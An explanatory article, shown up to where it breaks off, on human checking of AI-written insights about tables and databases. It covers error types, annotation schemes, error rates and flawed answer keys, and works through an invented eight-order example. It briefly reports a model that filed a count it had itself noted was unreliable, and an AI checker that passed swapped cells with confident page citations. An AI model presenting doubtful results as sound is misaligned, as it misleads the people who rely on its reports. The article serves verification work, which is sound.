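# Human checking of AI-written insights from structured data

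## What is checked, and how errors get in

Structured data is information in a fixed layout, usually a table in which each row, or record, describes one thing and each column holds one property of it. Examples include a shop's orders, a hospital's admissions and a bank's transactions. For decades, anyone who wanted to learn something from a large set of records had to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, or find an analyst who could. Large language models now do a good part of that work. Given a table or a whole database, they write statements about it, such as that sales rose in spring or that one clinic readmits more patients than the rest.

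An insight is a statement in words that a model makes about structured data. Sánchez Pérez, Boukhary and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Based Approach for Insight Generation in Data Analysis*, limit it to three sentences because readers of their company's product lost interest in anything longer. A claim is the smallest part of an insight that can be right or wrong by itself, and even a short insight usually contains more than one. For example, "Readmissions fell to 212 in March, the lowest of the year" contains two claims, a count and a ranking, and the count may be right while the ranking is wrong. Human checking means comparing such claims with the records behind them.

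Checking is necessary because a wrong insight reads as smoothly as a right one. *ConDABench* (2025), a test of models in conversations about data, describes models that cite a trend or number the data do not contain, or an outside report that does not exist. It calls this hallucination, meaning fabricating information or contradicting reality.

Better models have not removed the need for human checking. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) note in *Argo-Bench* that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 questions that models answer by writing queries, has risen from 23.8% to 96.7% (though an audit found faults in 62.8% of the answer queries released with the set). They then built a test that more closely resembles a real company, using a simulated food delivery business with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The best of 14 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8%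 of the 210 tasks.

### A small example

Eight invented orders are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

| Order | Customer | Region | Quarter | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adler | North | Q1 | 100 |
| 2 | Adler | North | Q2 | 300 |
| 3 | Brandt | North | Q2 | 200 |
| 4 | Costa | South | Q1 | 400 |
| 5 | Costa | South | Q2 | 200 |
| 6 | Demir | South | Q2 | 600 |
| 7 | Evans | South | Q1 | 200 |
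| 8 | Evans | South | Q2 | missing |

A second table lists the parcels that the shop sent out. Each order has one parcel, except orders 3 and 6, which have two each. A model with access to both tables writes this summary:

> Sales rose 86% from Q1 to Q2. The South brought in 2,000 of the 2,800 total. Costa placed the largest order, at 600. A new customer, Fischer, joined in Q2. The spring campaign drove the growth.

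Fischer is a fabricated entity, which is a person, product, place or event that an insight names but the records do not contain. Costa's order of 600 is a wrong relation, because the customer and the amount are both real but the amount belongs to another customer. The 2,000 and the 2,800 are aggregation errors, which are wrong totals, counts, averages, shares, rates or rankings computed over several records. The sentence about the campaign is an unsupported inference, which is a conclusion that the records do not justify even if it is true. No column contains data about campaigns. The 86% is harder to judge, because one Q2 order has no amount.

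### Reading the table, or querying it

A model can write a summary like this by reading the table as text. Software converts the table and places it in the prompt, the input that the model receives, and the model writes its answer from that without any other program doing the arithmetic. This may be adequate for eight orders.

Errors can arise when a table is too large to fit in the prompt. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a table of 48,213 car listings and a question about the average price of Toyotas made after 2015. The answer depends on 1,284 rows, but a prompt of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) holds only a fraction of them. However well the software picks the rows, the model receives only a sample, and its average may differ from the average of all 1,284. Looking up the price of one particular car is easier because it requires only one row.

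Fitting everything into the prompt does not fully solve the problem either. *Oolong* (2025), which tests models on questions whose answers depend on information spread across a long input, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from a score of 85.6 with 8,000 tokens to 46.4 with 128,000, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9 to 62.4. Both models are about a year old, so current models probably score differently.

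*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cite table content wrongly (a wrong value, a confused row or column, or invented content) or leave out rows that the question requires. On questions about Wikipedia tables, between 5.7% and 46.5% of responses had at least one such error, depending on the model. These were small models, and another model detected the errors, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that 47% of Qwen3-8B's responses with an error still reached the right final answer. A checker who looks only at the final answer will miss those errors, which matters if the report also prints the reasoning.

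The alternative is querying, in which the model writes SQL or a short program, usually in Python, and a database or an interpreter runs it over the full table. The model then puts the result into words. Sánchez Pérez and colleagues built such a system on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It begins with broad questions about the database, splits them into narrower ones, writes an SQL query for each, turns the results into written answers and condenses those answers into an insight. A final stage compares the insight with the answers and rewrites it where they conflict.

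Some systems are given no question to answer. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a database, SQL and Python, and little more than the name of a patient, a user or a company. The model chose what to investigate and when to stop. It wrote a paragraph of insight after each round and a report at the end, so a reviewer could check two sets of claims from each session.

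Querying can help a lot or not at all, depending on the questions. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without querying. On DABench, a set of 257 questions about single data files, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 36.6 when it received the files directly and 89.5 when it could run Python. On TableBench, a set of questions about single tables, it scored about 74 either way.

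Running code does not guarantee a correct insight. Sánchez Pérez and colleagues checked 321 claims by hand and found that their own system did well. A model reading a pasted table and ChatGPT's data analysis feature, which writes and runs Python, shared the lowest rank. Part of the gap arose because sentences of advice, which data can neither confirm nor refute, counted as zero.

A checker can inspect a query to see which table a number came from and how it was calculated. If the AI read the table instead of querying it, the checker has only the table and the AI's sentence, and has to redo the work.

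### Where errors enter

A model that queries a database has to choose data, filter it, often join it with other data, compute a result and describe it in words. A model that reads the data directly has to get the same things right, but leaves no separate steps for anyone to check afterwards. Some mistakes are harmless because they stop the process. *TAHOE* (2026), a system for improving model-written queries, distinguishes queries that the database rejects from queries that run but return the wrong data. Only a person or a comparison with known answers can reveal the second kind of error.

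Errors are not rare. Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, gave 236 analytical requests to a system built on GPT-4o and inspected the queries by hand. Every query ran, but 153 computed something other than what the request meant. Newer models may well do better, and some of these judgments depend on how one interprets a word like "unusual", but the kinds of mistake are still instructive.

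The first step is choosing data, and in a large company several tables may look equally suitable. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system at an online marketplace with 50 questions, running each question three times on each of two model configurations. In one run, the system compared first-quarter revenue with the year before and came within about 0.3% of the expected figure, but it used the wrong table, so its method would be wrong to repeat next quarter. The stronger configuration changed its tables or its reading of the question between runs on 41 of the 50 questions, so a reviewer who checks one answer learns little about the next answer to the same question.

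The choice can be subtler than which table to use. One task in the delivery simulation of Tomitsuka and colleagues depended on who counted as a member on a given day. Twenty-four failing runs used the contract dates to determine membership, although members whose card had failed lost their benefits weeks before the contract ended. Seven of those runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars.

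Data then need cleaning, and errors enter there too. *OGDA* (2026), which describes another data agent, lists skipped rows, mishandled headers, missing values, duplicates and wrong units or dates. In an example from *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a search pattern meant to extract a book's year of publication picked up part of its ISBN. In the order table, order 8 has no amount. Software that treats the missing amount as zero will produce the same total as software that skips the row, but a different average.

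Filtering determines which records are included. A filter for "200 or more" includes three more of the eight orders than one for "over 200", though the phrases sound alike. Mahmud and Kandogan found "severe collisions" interpreted as collisions with at least ten people injured, a threshold with no stated basis, and a "sustained negative balance" interpreted as any single balance below zero. An overly narrow filter can also hide a tie. *TAHOE* describes a query that returned one top row when the user wanted everyone who shared first place.

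A join matches the rows of one table with the rows of another through a shared value, such as the order number. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of a test for data pipelines, describes two common faults. An inner join keeps only rows with a partner in both tables, so it can silently drop valid records. A full outer join also keeps the unmatched rows from both sides and can create meaningless combinations. Even a correctly matched join can lead to errors later. Joining the eight orders to their parcels gives ten rows, because orders 3 and 6 appear twice, each time with the full amount, and a total taken over those rows would count both amounts twice. A join on the wrong value can also put a correct amount beside the wrong customer.

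When a program does the arithmetic, computing errors usually come from using the wrong formula. Mahmud and Kandogan give two examples. A system asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate may rank them by number of deaths, which puts the busiest intersections on top. A system asked for the total repayment on a loan may add the principal to instalments that already include it. In the delivery simulation, 46 of 47 completed runs miscounted the location reports sent by couriers' phones, because the app reported every half hour while the warehouse kept only hourly entries. One model detected the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports were sent, but filed that count anyway.

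The evidence is mixed on errors in the last step, when the system puts query results into words. Sánchez Pérez and colleagues reviewed 58 randomly chosen summaries and answers from their system and found no hallucinations, meaning content absent from the query results. Most of the system's errors arose earlier, when it turned questions into queries. Kolli and colleagues found answers that directly contradicted their own query results in 11 of 150 runs with the stronger model configuration and 8 of 150 with the weaker one. The first system had a final stage that compared the text with the results, which may explain some of the difference.

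Wording can also introduce causal claims. For this reason, Jin and colleagues separate the numbers a calculation produced from the judgements the model drew from them in words. Someone can rerun the calculation behind "sales rose 86%", but that won't settle whether a campaign caused the rise.

Errors also spread from one result to another. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test in which later questions build on earlier ones, attributes 29% of lost points to answers that were wrong because they reused a wrong result from another question. Two wrong numbers in one summary may therefore come from a single mistake, and a checker who finds the first can look for more in the results that build on it.

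### Three purposes of checking

People check insights to correct a report, estimate how often a system is wrong, or test an AI judge. A checking design that suits one purpose can work badly for another.

An editor correcting a report before release needs to check every claim, because a single wrong total can discredit the whole report. It makes sense to start with the claims that seem odd or would do the most damage if wrong. The editor only has to correct that one report, so there is no need to take a random sample or count the errors.

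To estimate a system's error rate, checkers need to draw insights at random from everything it produces, apply the same rules to each one, and judge the original wording before anyone repairs it. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) provides an example, although it used text rather than tables. A model had listed the sources, topics and methods in segments of equity research reports. Two students compared its output with 198 randomly selected segments and found an accuracy of 73.23%. That figure describes the system as a whole, not whether its output for any particular segment is correct. If the students had chosen suspicious segments, as an editor sensibly would, they would probably have found more errors and underestimated the system's accuracy.

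An AI judge is a language model that labels another model's claims as right or wrong, and researchers can test it against human verdicts. Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*, had three experts score 100 randomly chosen responses on the five scales their judge used. Human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the judge can compare overall quality, but weaker evidence that it catches errors, because the scales also covered qualities such as relevance and language. A judge can rank responses much as people do and still miss a false total.

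To test for that, people must label individual claims before they see the judge's verdict. Many of the claims must also be wrong, because if only 5 in 100 are, a judge that approves everything will agree with the people 95% of the time.

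## Setting the standard: reference data, claims and error types

Two careful people can check the same sentence against the same table and reach different verdicts. For example, the claim that sales rose 86% is right if totals include only orders with a recorded amount, but it can't be confirmed if totals must include all eight orders. The checkers need a rule for what totals include before they read the insight, because someone who has seen the model's answer may choose the rule that fits it.

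### Fixing the reference data

The reference data are the fixed copy of the records that people check insights against. A live database is unsuitable because it changes. If a clerk enters the missing amount for order 8 on Tuesday, a total that was right on Monday becomes wrong, and the checker may blame the model. The copy needs a date and should contain the same data the model had.

Answer keys change too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited the answers to two sets of SQL questions, Spider 2.0-Snow and BIRD Mini-Dev. They noted using the Spider answers as of August 20, 2025. Those answers changed on October 29, so without the date readers could not tell which version the audit covers.

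Fields need definitions, even when their names look obvious. In both sets, the most common fault Jin and Zhu found was a poor understanding of the data. For example, one database of Californian schools has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts. The people who prepared the set had labelled the column "unuseful" and ignored it when answering several questions about schools. Other answers were wrong because their writers did not know the subject. They used K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten, to answer questions about grades 1 to 12. They also calculated patients' ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which makes anyone whose birthday is still to come that year a year too old.

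Units and dates cause similar trouble. Kasner and Dušek (2024) noticed in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* that models fill in a unit when the data do not include one. A checker will usually spot a temperature in the wrong unit, but a wind speed of 12 could plausibly be in metres per second or kilometres per hour, and the checker would have to guess. In four of the Spider answers, the database treated the end date of a period as midnight at the start of that day, so the query left out almost everything from the last day.

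The standard also has to specify which source to use when two conflict. Jin and Zhu describe a medical database whose patient and examination tables both have a "Diagnosis" column. One question asks for the doctor's diagnosis without indicating which table to use.

A few rules are enough for the eight orders. All amounts are in one currency, and a quarter runs to the end of its last day. Totals leave out orders with no amount, and a report that uses such a total should mention the missing amounts. The order table is the authority on what a customer paid, whatever the parcel table contains.

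### Truth in the data and truth in the world

Suppose Fischer did open an account with the shop in Q2 but has not ordered anything yet. The sentence about Fischer is then true, although nothing in the order table supports it. Checkers need to know in advance whether to count it as an error.

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, define an error as a statement that is false in the real world. They asked people to find such errors in basketball reports that software had written from game statistics. In one of their examples, a system with no data on future games made up a sentence saying that a team's next game was away in Boston. Thomson and Reiter don't count this as an error if the team really did play in Boston next.

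In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) argue for checking claims against the world rather than the input data, mainly because of inferences that are likely but not certain. For example, the data may mark a game as a home game for Memphis without naming the arena. The game almost certainly took place in Memphis, though the league occasionally plays elsewhere. Someone who requires support in the data will always mark "in Memphis" as an error, while someone who checks against the world will mark it only in the rare case when it is false. Thomson and colleagues do not want to discourage such inferences, which they say provide much of what a written summary offers over a table or a chart. They add that experts who check against the world can rely on what they know and on websites they already use, without having to find out whether each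 true fact was in the system's input. And when a system draws on databases, free-text reports and the internet, it is almost impossible to specify its input.

Kasner and Dušek chose the stricter rule. They compared each text with the input data and marked whatever the data did not support. One reason to mark even a lucky guess as an error is that it reads the same as a sound calculation but is less likely to be right again next quarter. Thomson and Reiter's own experience gives the rule some support. The statements their annotators could not check usually seemed to be false, because the systems had no data to base them on. The stricter rule is also often the only practical one for private records, such as a shop's customer list, which checkers cannot look up in a public source as they can a basketball score.

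Checkers choose the reference data, so they can ask whether a claim follows from those records, whatever else the model read. This makes the difficulty of specifying a system's input less serious than it seems. For insights meant to describe a particular database, the stricter rule seems the better default, provided that unsupported claims and contradicted claims get different labels. If someone later confirms that Fischer exists, the team can change that one verdict without repeating the check. The term "unsupported inference" already fits the stricter rule, since it includes conclusions that happen to be true.

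The choice also affects what "hallucination" means. *ConDABench* uses the word for both fabricated information and statements that contradict reality. The annotation guidelines in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) count factual errors, hallucinations and missing information separately, and treat a contradiction of the input as a factual error. A wrong birth date would therefore be a hallucination in the first study but not in the second, so their hallucination rates are not comparable.

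### Splitting a summary into claims

With those rules in place, a checker can divide the example summary into six claims.

| Claim | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rose 86% from Q1 to Q2 | 700 to 1,300, a rise of 85.7% | Right |
| The South brought in 2,000 | 1,400 | Wrong |
| The total was 2,800 | 2,000 | Wrong |
| Costa placed the largest order, at 600 | Demir placed it | Wrong |
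| Fischer, a new customer, joined in Q2 | No customer called Fischer | Unsupported |
| The spring campaign drove the growth | No data on campaigns | Unsupported |

The first verdict depends on a tolerance for rounding. A simple rule is that a figure is right if the exact value rounds to it at the precision used in the text, so if the exact value is 85.7%, 86% passes and 85% fails. Without such a rule, one checker will accept "almost 90%" and another will not. The verdict also depends on leaving out order 8, since any positive amount for that order would make the true rise larger than 85.7%.

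The regional figure and the total are in the same sentence, and both are wrong. Thomson and Reiter faced a similar problem with scores such as "30-20", which some of their annotators marked as one error and others as two. Their guidelines count two errors if both numbers are wrong. Both errors in the shop's summary come from joining the orders to the parcels, which counts orders 3 and 6 twice and produces exactly 2,000 and 2,800. Someone repairing the system may care more about this cause, but a reader who copies either figure into a budget has a wrong number. It therefore makes sense to count both errors and note that they share a cause. Checking only the South's share would miss them, because 2,000 of 2,800 is 71%, close to the true share of 70%.

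Replacing "Costa" with "Demir" corrects the claim about Costa in one change. Keeping "Costa" takes two, because the sentence would have to read "the second-largest order, at 400". Thomson and Reiter told annotators to prefer the correction with the fewest changes. In their example, a report credits one player with another player's 30 points and 6 rebounds, and correcting the name fixes both numbers.

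This rule is harder to apply when a sentence has many errors. Thomson and colleagues describe a sentence about a player called "Dwyane Dragic", who did not exist. One annotator thought it was about Goran Dragić and marked seven errors, including the team. Another thought it was about Lou Williams and marked eight. The first reading follows the rule, but finding it means trying several corrections and counting the changes each requires. Today's models probably write few sentences with this many errors, but the same problem can arise whenever a row of correct figures appears under the wrong name.

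Vague words need definitions. "Costa led the South" could refer to total sales, where Costa and Demir tie at 600, or to the number of orders, where Costa and Evans tie at two. Under either reading, the claim is right only if a tie counts as leading. Thomson and Reiter had this problem with "frontcourt", which some basketball followers take to mean three players and others two. They tried a glossary but dropped it, partly because people who thought they knew a word did not look it up. Putting the definition beside the claim on the checking form may work better.

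Some teams will also want to record how serious an error is. Thomson and colleagues point out that the size of a numerical error can be a poor guide to its seriousness. If a player had 9 rebounds, writing 10 may be worse than writing 8, because 10 is a threshold for a "double-double", a standard mark of a good performance. Sales targets and clinical cut-offs create the same problem.

### Thomson and Reiter's protocol

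Much of the current practice for labelling errors comes from Thomson and Reiter's 2020 experiment. It used 21 basketball reports averaging 289 words, seven from each of three systems. Annotators received each report as a Word document. They marked every error they found, assigned it to a category and supplied a correction.

Recruiting people who could do this was difficult. Thomson and Reiter advertised on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and set a test in which candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text. Of the 18 people who took the test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three, who all played or watched basketball regularly, annotated all 21 reports. When they disagreed, the majority view was used unless someone had clearly broken the written rules.

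They found 418 errors, about 20 per report. The last column below shows how many errors all three people put in the same category.

| Category | What it covers | Errors | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A wrong number, in digits or words | 184 | 124 |
| Name | A wrong person, place, organisation or day of the week | 105 | 75 |
| Word | Any other wrong word | 80 | 29 |
| Context | A phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion | 19 | 7 |
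| Not checkable | The information is missing or would take too long to find | 6 | 1 |
| Other | Anything else | 3 | 1 |
| No majority | Annotators chose different categories | 21 | 0 |

The context category covers statements that are literally true but misleading in context. One report on a Memphis win gave a Memphis player's points and followed this with the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", which implies that Thomas also played for Memphis, although he scored his 15 points for the other team.

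Agreement on the type of error was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good, but the table shows that all three people agreed on about two thirds of the number errors and only 36% of the word errors. Most disagreements arose because one person had left an error unmarked, usually by overlooking it.

Each annotator received $8 per report, for about 25 minutes of work. With the marketplace's fees, three annotators cost about $30 per report, and the researchers spent another half hour on each report. Thomson and Reiter also tried using five annotators and found little difference in the results. Reiter (2023) defends the expense in a blog post also titled *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*. He argues that the usual alternative, asking people to rate a text's accuracy on a scale, does not show what kinds of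 errors the text contains or how bad they are.

The three systems date from 2017 to 2020 and were much weaker than today's models, so their 20 errors per report can't be used to predict how many a current model will make. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, used the same method to provide the correct answers for a competition between error-finding techniques, and later researchers adapted the method's categories.

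### Four categories, and how they map

Kasner and Dušek replaced the six categories with four. A claim is incorrect if it contradicts the data, not checkable if the data cannot settle it, and misleading if it gives a false impression in context. The fourth category, other, covers problems such as bad grammar, repetition and irrelevance. They merged wrong names and wrong numbers to make the boundaries clearer and help annotators agree.

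Their example uses a record for a phone that comes in black, blue and grey and has a 320x240 display. A text that gives the display as 320x320 is incorrect. A statement that the phone is made in Finland is not checkable, because the record doesn't include a place of manufacture. A statement that the phone is available in black is true but misleading, because it suggests that there are no other colours.

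The scheme is still in use. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) applied it to weather forecasts, ice hockey reports, phone descriptions, chart captions and short descriptions of people and places. Its rules allow rounded values and small differences in the spelling of names. Repeated text counts as a single error, and omissions are not counted. Ignoring omissions keeps accuracy separate from coverage, but it also means a summary can get a perfect score while leaving out the most important fact in the table.

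Three researchers labelled 240 of these texts. Song and colleagues measured their agreement on the number of errors in each text with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is again perfect and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.55 for incorrect claims, 0.53 for claims that were not checkable and 0.03 for misleading ones, so the researchers agreed on the number of misleading claims barely more than they would have by chance. (Thomson and Reiter's 0.79 is not comparable, because it measures agreement on the type of error.) One possible remedy is for checkers to write down the false conclusion that a reader would draw, so that a colleague can compare it with the records.

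Neither scheme matches the four error types in the example summary exactly.

| Error type | Example | Thomson and Reiter | Kasner and Dušek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | Fischer | Name, if no such customer exists | Not checkable or incorrect |
| Wrong relation | Costa's order of 600 | Name or number | Incorrect |
| Aggregation error | The total of 2,800 | Number, or word for a ranking | Incorrect |
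| Unsupported inference | The campaign drove the growth | Not checkable, or word if known to be false | Not checkable or misleading |

The label for the claim that Fischer joined depends on whether the order table lists every customer. If it does, the records contradict the claim, and the claim is incorrect. If people can register without ordering, the claim is not checkable. The definitions of the reference data should settle this.

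The claim about Costa is ambiguous in another way. The 600 is the amount of Demir's order, which makes the error a wrong relation. But Costa's two orders also add up to 600, so the model may have ranked customers by their totals and then described the result as a single order, which would be an aggregation error. A checker can't tell which happened from the sentence alone, but might be able to from the query. Without the query, the checker can apply the fewest-changes rule, label the error a wrong relation and leave the cause open.

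Broad error categories, especially a single "incorrect" category, also hide differences that matter for fixing a system. Thomson and Reiter's 184 number errors include values copied from the wrong place as well as wrong sums, so the total does not measure how often the systems failed at arithmetic. It might also leave out wrong rankings, because the annotators marked "leading" as a word error when another player had scored more.

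A written order of priority can settle some of these cases. When an error fits several categories, Thomson and colleagues choose the first that applies from name, number, context, word, not checkable and other. But when four people reviewed the categories of 796 errors on which the original annotators had not fully agreed, all four confirmed the recorded category for only 84%. Number and word were easy to confuse in phrases such as "a pair", and so were name and context. Teams can also add categories. For texts about politics, Thomson and colleagues separated dates from names, and they suggest a category for wrong medications in medical reports.

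### Error rates per claim and per report

The claim error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the report error rate is the share of reports with at least one wrong claim. A system can have a low claim error rate and still have a high report error rate. For example, if 3% of claims are wrong, each report has 20 claims and errors occur independently, the chance that all the claims in a report are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. About 46% of reports would therefore contain at least one error.

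Errors are often not independent, as the double-counted parcels show. If claims went wrong only in pairs, each report would have ten chances of an error instead of 20, and about 26% of reports would contain one, even though the claim error rate would still be 3%. A team that wants to know how many reports are free of errors should therefore count error-free reports directly.

The two measures can rank systems differently. In Kasner and Dušek's results, texts by the model Mistral averaged more errors than texts by Llama 2 (3.85 against 3.18), but a smaller share of Mistral's texts had any error (81% against 86%). Mistral's texts were also longer, which gave more opportunity for errors.

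The claim error rate also depends on how checkers split the text into claims. Five of the six claims in the example summary are wrong or unsupported, or 83%. If a checker treats the South's sales and the total as one claim, the rate is four in five, or 80%. If another checker splits the Costa sentence into "the largest order was 600", which is true, and "Costa placed it", which is false, the rate is five in seven, or 71%. The report error rate is the same in all three cases. Comparing two systems requires the same splitting rules for both, and ideally the same people to apply them.

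A claim error rate also requires a count of the correct claims. Thomson and Reiter's annotators marked only errors, so their study gives errors per report but not the share of claims that were wrong. To calculate that share, annotators have to list every claim first, which takes longer but makes it harder to skip a sentence that looks fine.

The acceptable error rate depends on the use. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a published sports report should average fewer than one error, and preferably 0.1, while a medical report that supports clinical decisions should average fewer than 0.001. In a report with 20 claims, 0.1 errors is a claim error rate of 0.5%, and 0.001 errors is a rate of 0.005%. These targets are two researchers' judgments, not established standards, but they show why 3% may be far too high.

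### When the reference answers are wrong

Many tests compare a model's insights with reference answers that people prepared beforehand, rather than with the records. This is faster, but any error in a reference answer can lead to a wrong verdict on the model.

*InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 randomly chosen items from InsightBench, an earlier test with 475 reference insights. Some items had no goal, no table or no insight. One question required a comparison of departments, although the table had no department column. Two reference insights for the same table both stated that most hardware incidents involved printers, so a model that missed this pattern would lose credit twice. The scoring also did not penalize false insights, because it measured only how many reference insights a model had found.

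Not every fault that Zhu and colleagues list is clear-cut. They reject a reference insight that there is too little data to identify trends for cost reduction goals, because the table has a "Cost Reduction" category. But that category may have too few rows to show a trend, so the insight may have been right.

They built a replacement with 1,000 insights, which a model helped to write and people reviewed. Human annotators rated 93.5% of the insights correct, meaning that they matched the goal and the table and had no factual errors. This is better than the original, but if 6.5% of the answers are faulty, the test still cannot reliably distinguish a system that is wrong 3% of the time from one that is wrong 6% of the time.

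Reference queries have similar problems. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples, had people judge each one, and then searched the same databases for similar faults. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers (62.8%). These figures overstate how many answers were simply wrong because they include questions with more than one reasonable interpretation, but ambiguity affected fewer than a third of the faulty examples in either set.

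To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from the larger set that includes BIRD Mini-Dev, corrected the 48 that needed it and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Another fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

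Many of CHESS's answers were originally marked wrong only because the answer key was faulty. Conversely, one system lost credit on two questions after the key was corrected because, like the person who wrote the answer, it had counted repeated entries more than once. Wrong queries could also produce the right result by luck. In six examples, Jin and Zhu had to add or change records in the database so that a wrong query would give a different answer. The eight orders have the same weakness, because a query that treats the missing amount as zero would still return the correct total.

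Texts by human experts are not a safe reference either. Thomson and colleagues had annotators check 40 human-written basketball reports that researchers had used to train and test systems. The annotators found 63 errors, not counting statements they could not check. Some were matters of opinion, such as whether a team was "desperate", but others were clear mistakes, such as writing 43 minutes instead of 34.

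When an insight and its reference answer disagree, the checker should go back to the records before deciding which is wrong. The checker should also do this for some of the cases where they agree, because a mistake shared by the model and the answer key will otherwise look like a success. If the key changes, the team needs to give it a new date and rescore every system, including those that did well under the old version.

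## Checking names, relations and totals against the records

Checking an insight against the records works best in a fixed order. The checker starts with names, because a customer who does not exist has no amounts to look up. Single values come next and totals last, because checking a total means finding the right rows and then checking the arithmetic.

### Looking up names

A checker can verify a name by searching the column that should contain it. In the order table, searches for "Fischer", "Fisher" and "Fisch" all find nothing. Trying variants helps because reports and databases often use different names for the same thing. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested models on 271,718 vehicle complaints from a US safety agency. The data contain "CHEVROLET" but not "Chevy", and "Chrysler (FCA US, LLC)" but not "Stellantis", its parent company. A checker who searched only for the everyday name would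 wrongly conclude that the AI had invented it. One company can also appear under several names. Ford Motor Company makes both Fords and Lincolns, so a search for "Ford" would find only some of the complaints about its cars.

Several things can also share a name. Jin and Zhu found a question about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, although the database contained more than one race with that name. The order table has no customer numbers, so orders 1 and 2 could belong to two different people called Adler. "Adler spent 400" is true only if both orders belong to the same person. If the data include a customer number, the checker should search by that rather than by name.

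Words attached to a name need checking too. Suppose the summary had called Demir the new customer. The table wouldn't support "new". Demir's only order in it is from Q2, but the table starts in Q1, so it can't show whether Demir ordered anything the year before.

### Finding the row and reading the value

Searching for the name first is a safer way to check the claim that Costa placed an order of 600. A search for 600 finds a row, and a hurried checker may stop there without looking at whose order it is. A search for Costa finds orders of 400 and 200, so the claim is wrong. A search for 600 then shows that Demir placed that order, which gives the correction.

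An insight has to match the records on more than name and amount. In *VADE* (2026), a system for producing verified analyses from professional sources, a worker compares each piece of evidence with the analysis on entity, period, unit, basis and population. Basis means how a figure was measured, such as before or after refunds, and population means which records it covers. Direction also has to match. "Costa's orders rose from 200 to 400" has the right customer and two real amounts, but the orders fell from 400 in Q1 to 200 in Q2.

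Checking that a value comes from the right column matters as much as checking that it comes from the right row. In one database that Jin and Zhu audited, one table records who owns each post in an online forum and another records who edited it. For six questions about people's own posts, the answer key used the editors, so every name in those answers could belong to a real forum user and still be wrong. In another case, a query had the latitude and longitude in the wrong order, which moved the search to a different part of the world without causing an error message.

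Models can also credit a famous name with something someone else did. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had two open models from 2024 summarise 30 basketball games from play-by-play data, which list every shot, foul and rebound in over 450 rows per game. Both models sometimes credited LeBron James, the best-known player on the court, with baskets scored by less famous teammates. These errors were infrequent, but a checker with little time might look first at claims about the biggest customer or the best-known product.

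Wrong names seem easier to miss than wrong numbers. When two people independently annotated nine of the basketball summaries, they agreed on 108 of 112 number errors but only 15 of 21 name errors. In most of the other six name errors, only one person had marked an error. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because readers have no reason to pause at a real player's name in a sentence about basketball.

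### An AI checker and swapped cells

A test with deliberately swapped data shows that a checker can do badly on wrong relations. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a spreadsheet against its 10 source documents. A person had copied passages from the documents into the spreadsheet, which had one row per document and a column for each kind of information, such as a policy's strengths or weaknesses.

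The researchers then planted errors by changing publication dates, inserting random sentences, and swapping the contents of two columns and of rows. The model found 2 of the 39 errors. It accepted nine of the ten wrong dates and missed every swap. It marked the 40 cells with misplaced content as correct and cited page numbers for them.

Most of the swapped text was real, so a checker who only looked for a passage somewhere in the documents would have found it. The checker should have compared the passage with the row and column it was placed in. The model had evidently not made that comparison, but the page numbers made its verdicts look well founded. A more useful verdict would include the row, the name in it and the value, because a person can confirm all three at a glance.

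The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, long documents in batches with deliberately simple instructions. Current models would probably do better, especially on a short table. The test is still worth running on any checker, human or AI, because it takes a few minutes to set up and the correct answers are known.

Checking totals will not reveal these errors. Suppose someone swapped the amounts of orders 5 and 6, so that Costa had the 600 and Demir the 200. Both orders are from the South and from Q2, so the regional, quarterly and grand totals would all stay the same. A checker would find the swap only by looking up the individual row.

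### Recomputing a total

Models that read data as text often get sums wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found 3,312 errors in 180 summaries, or about four per 100 words. One summary gave LeBron James and Anthony Davis a combined 63 points when they had scored 77. Another credited the Houston Rockets with a "10-0 run" (ten unanswered points) in a stretch where they scored six points and their opponents seven. The study does not count wrong sums separately from miscopied scores.

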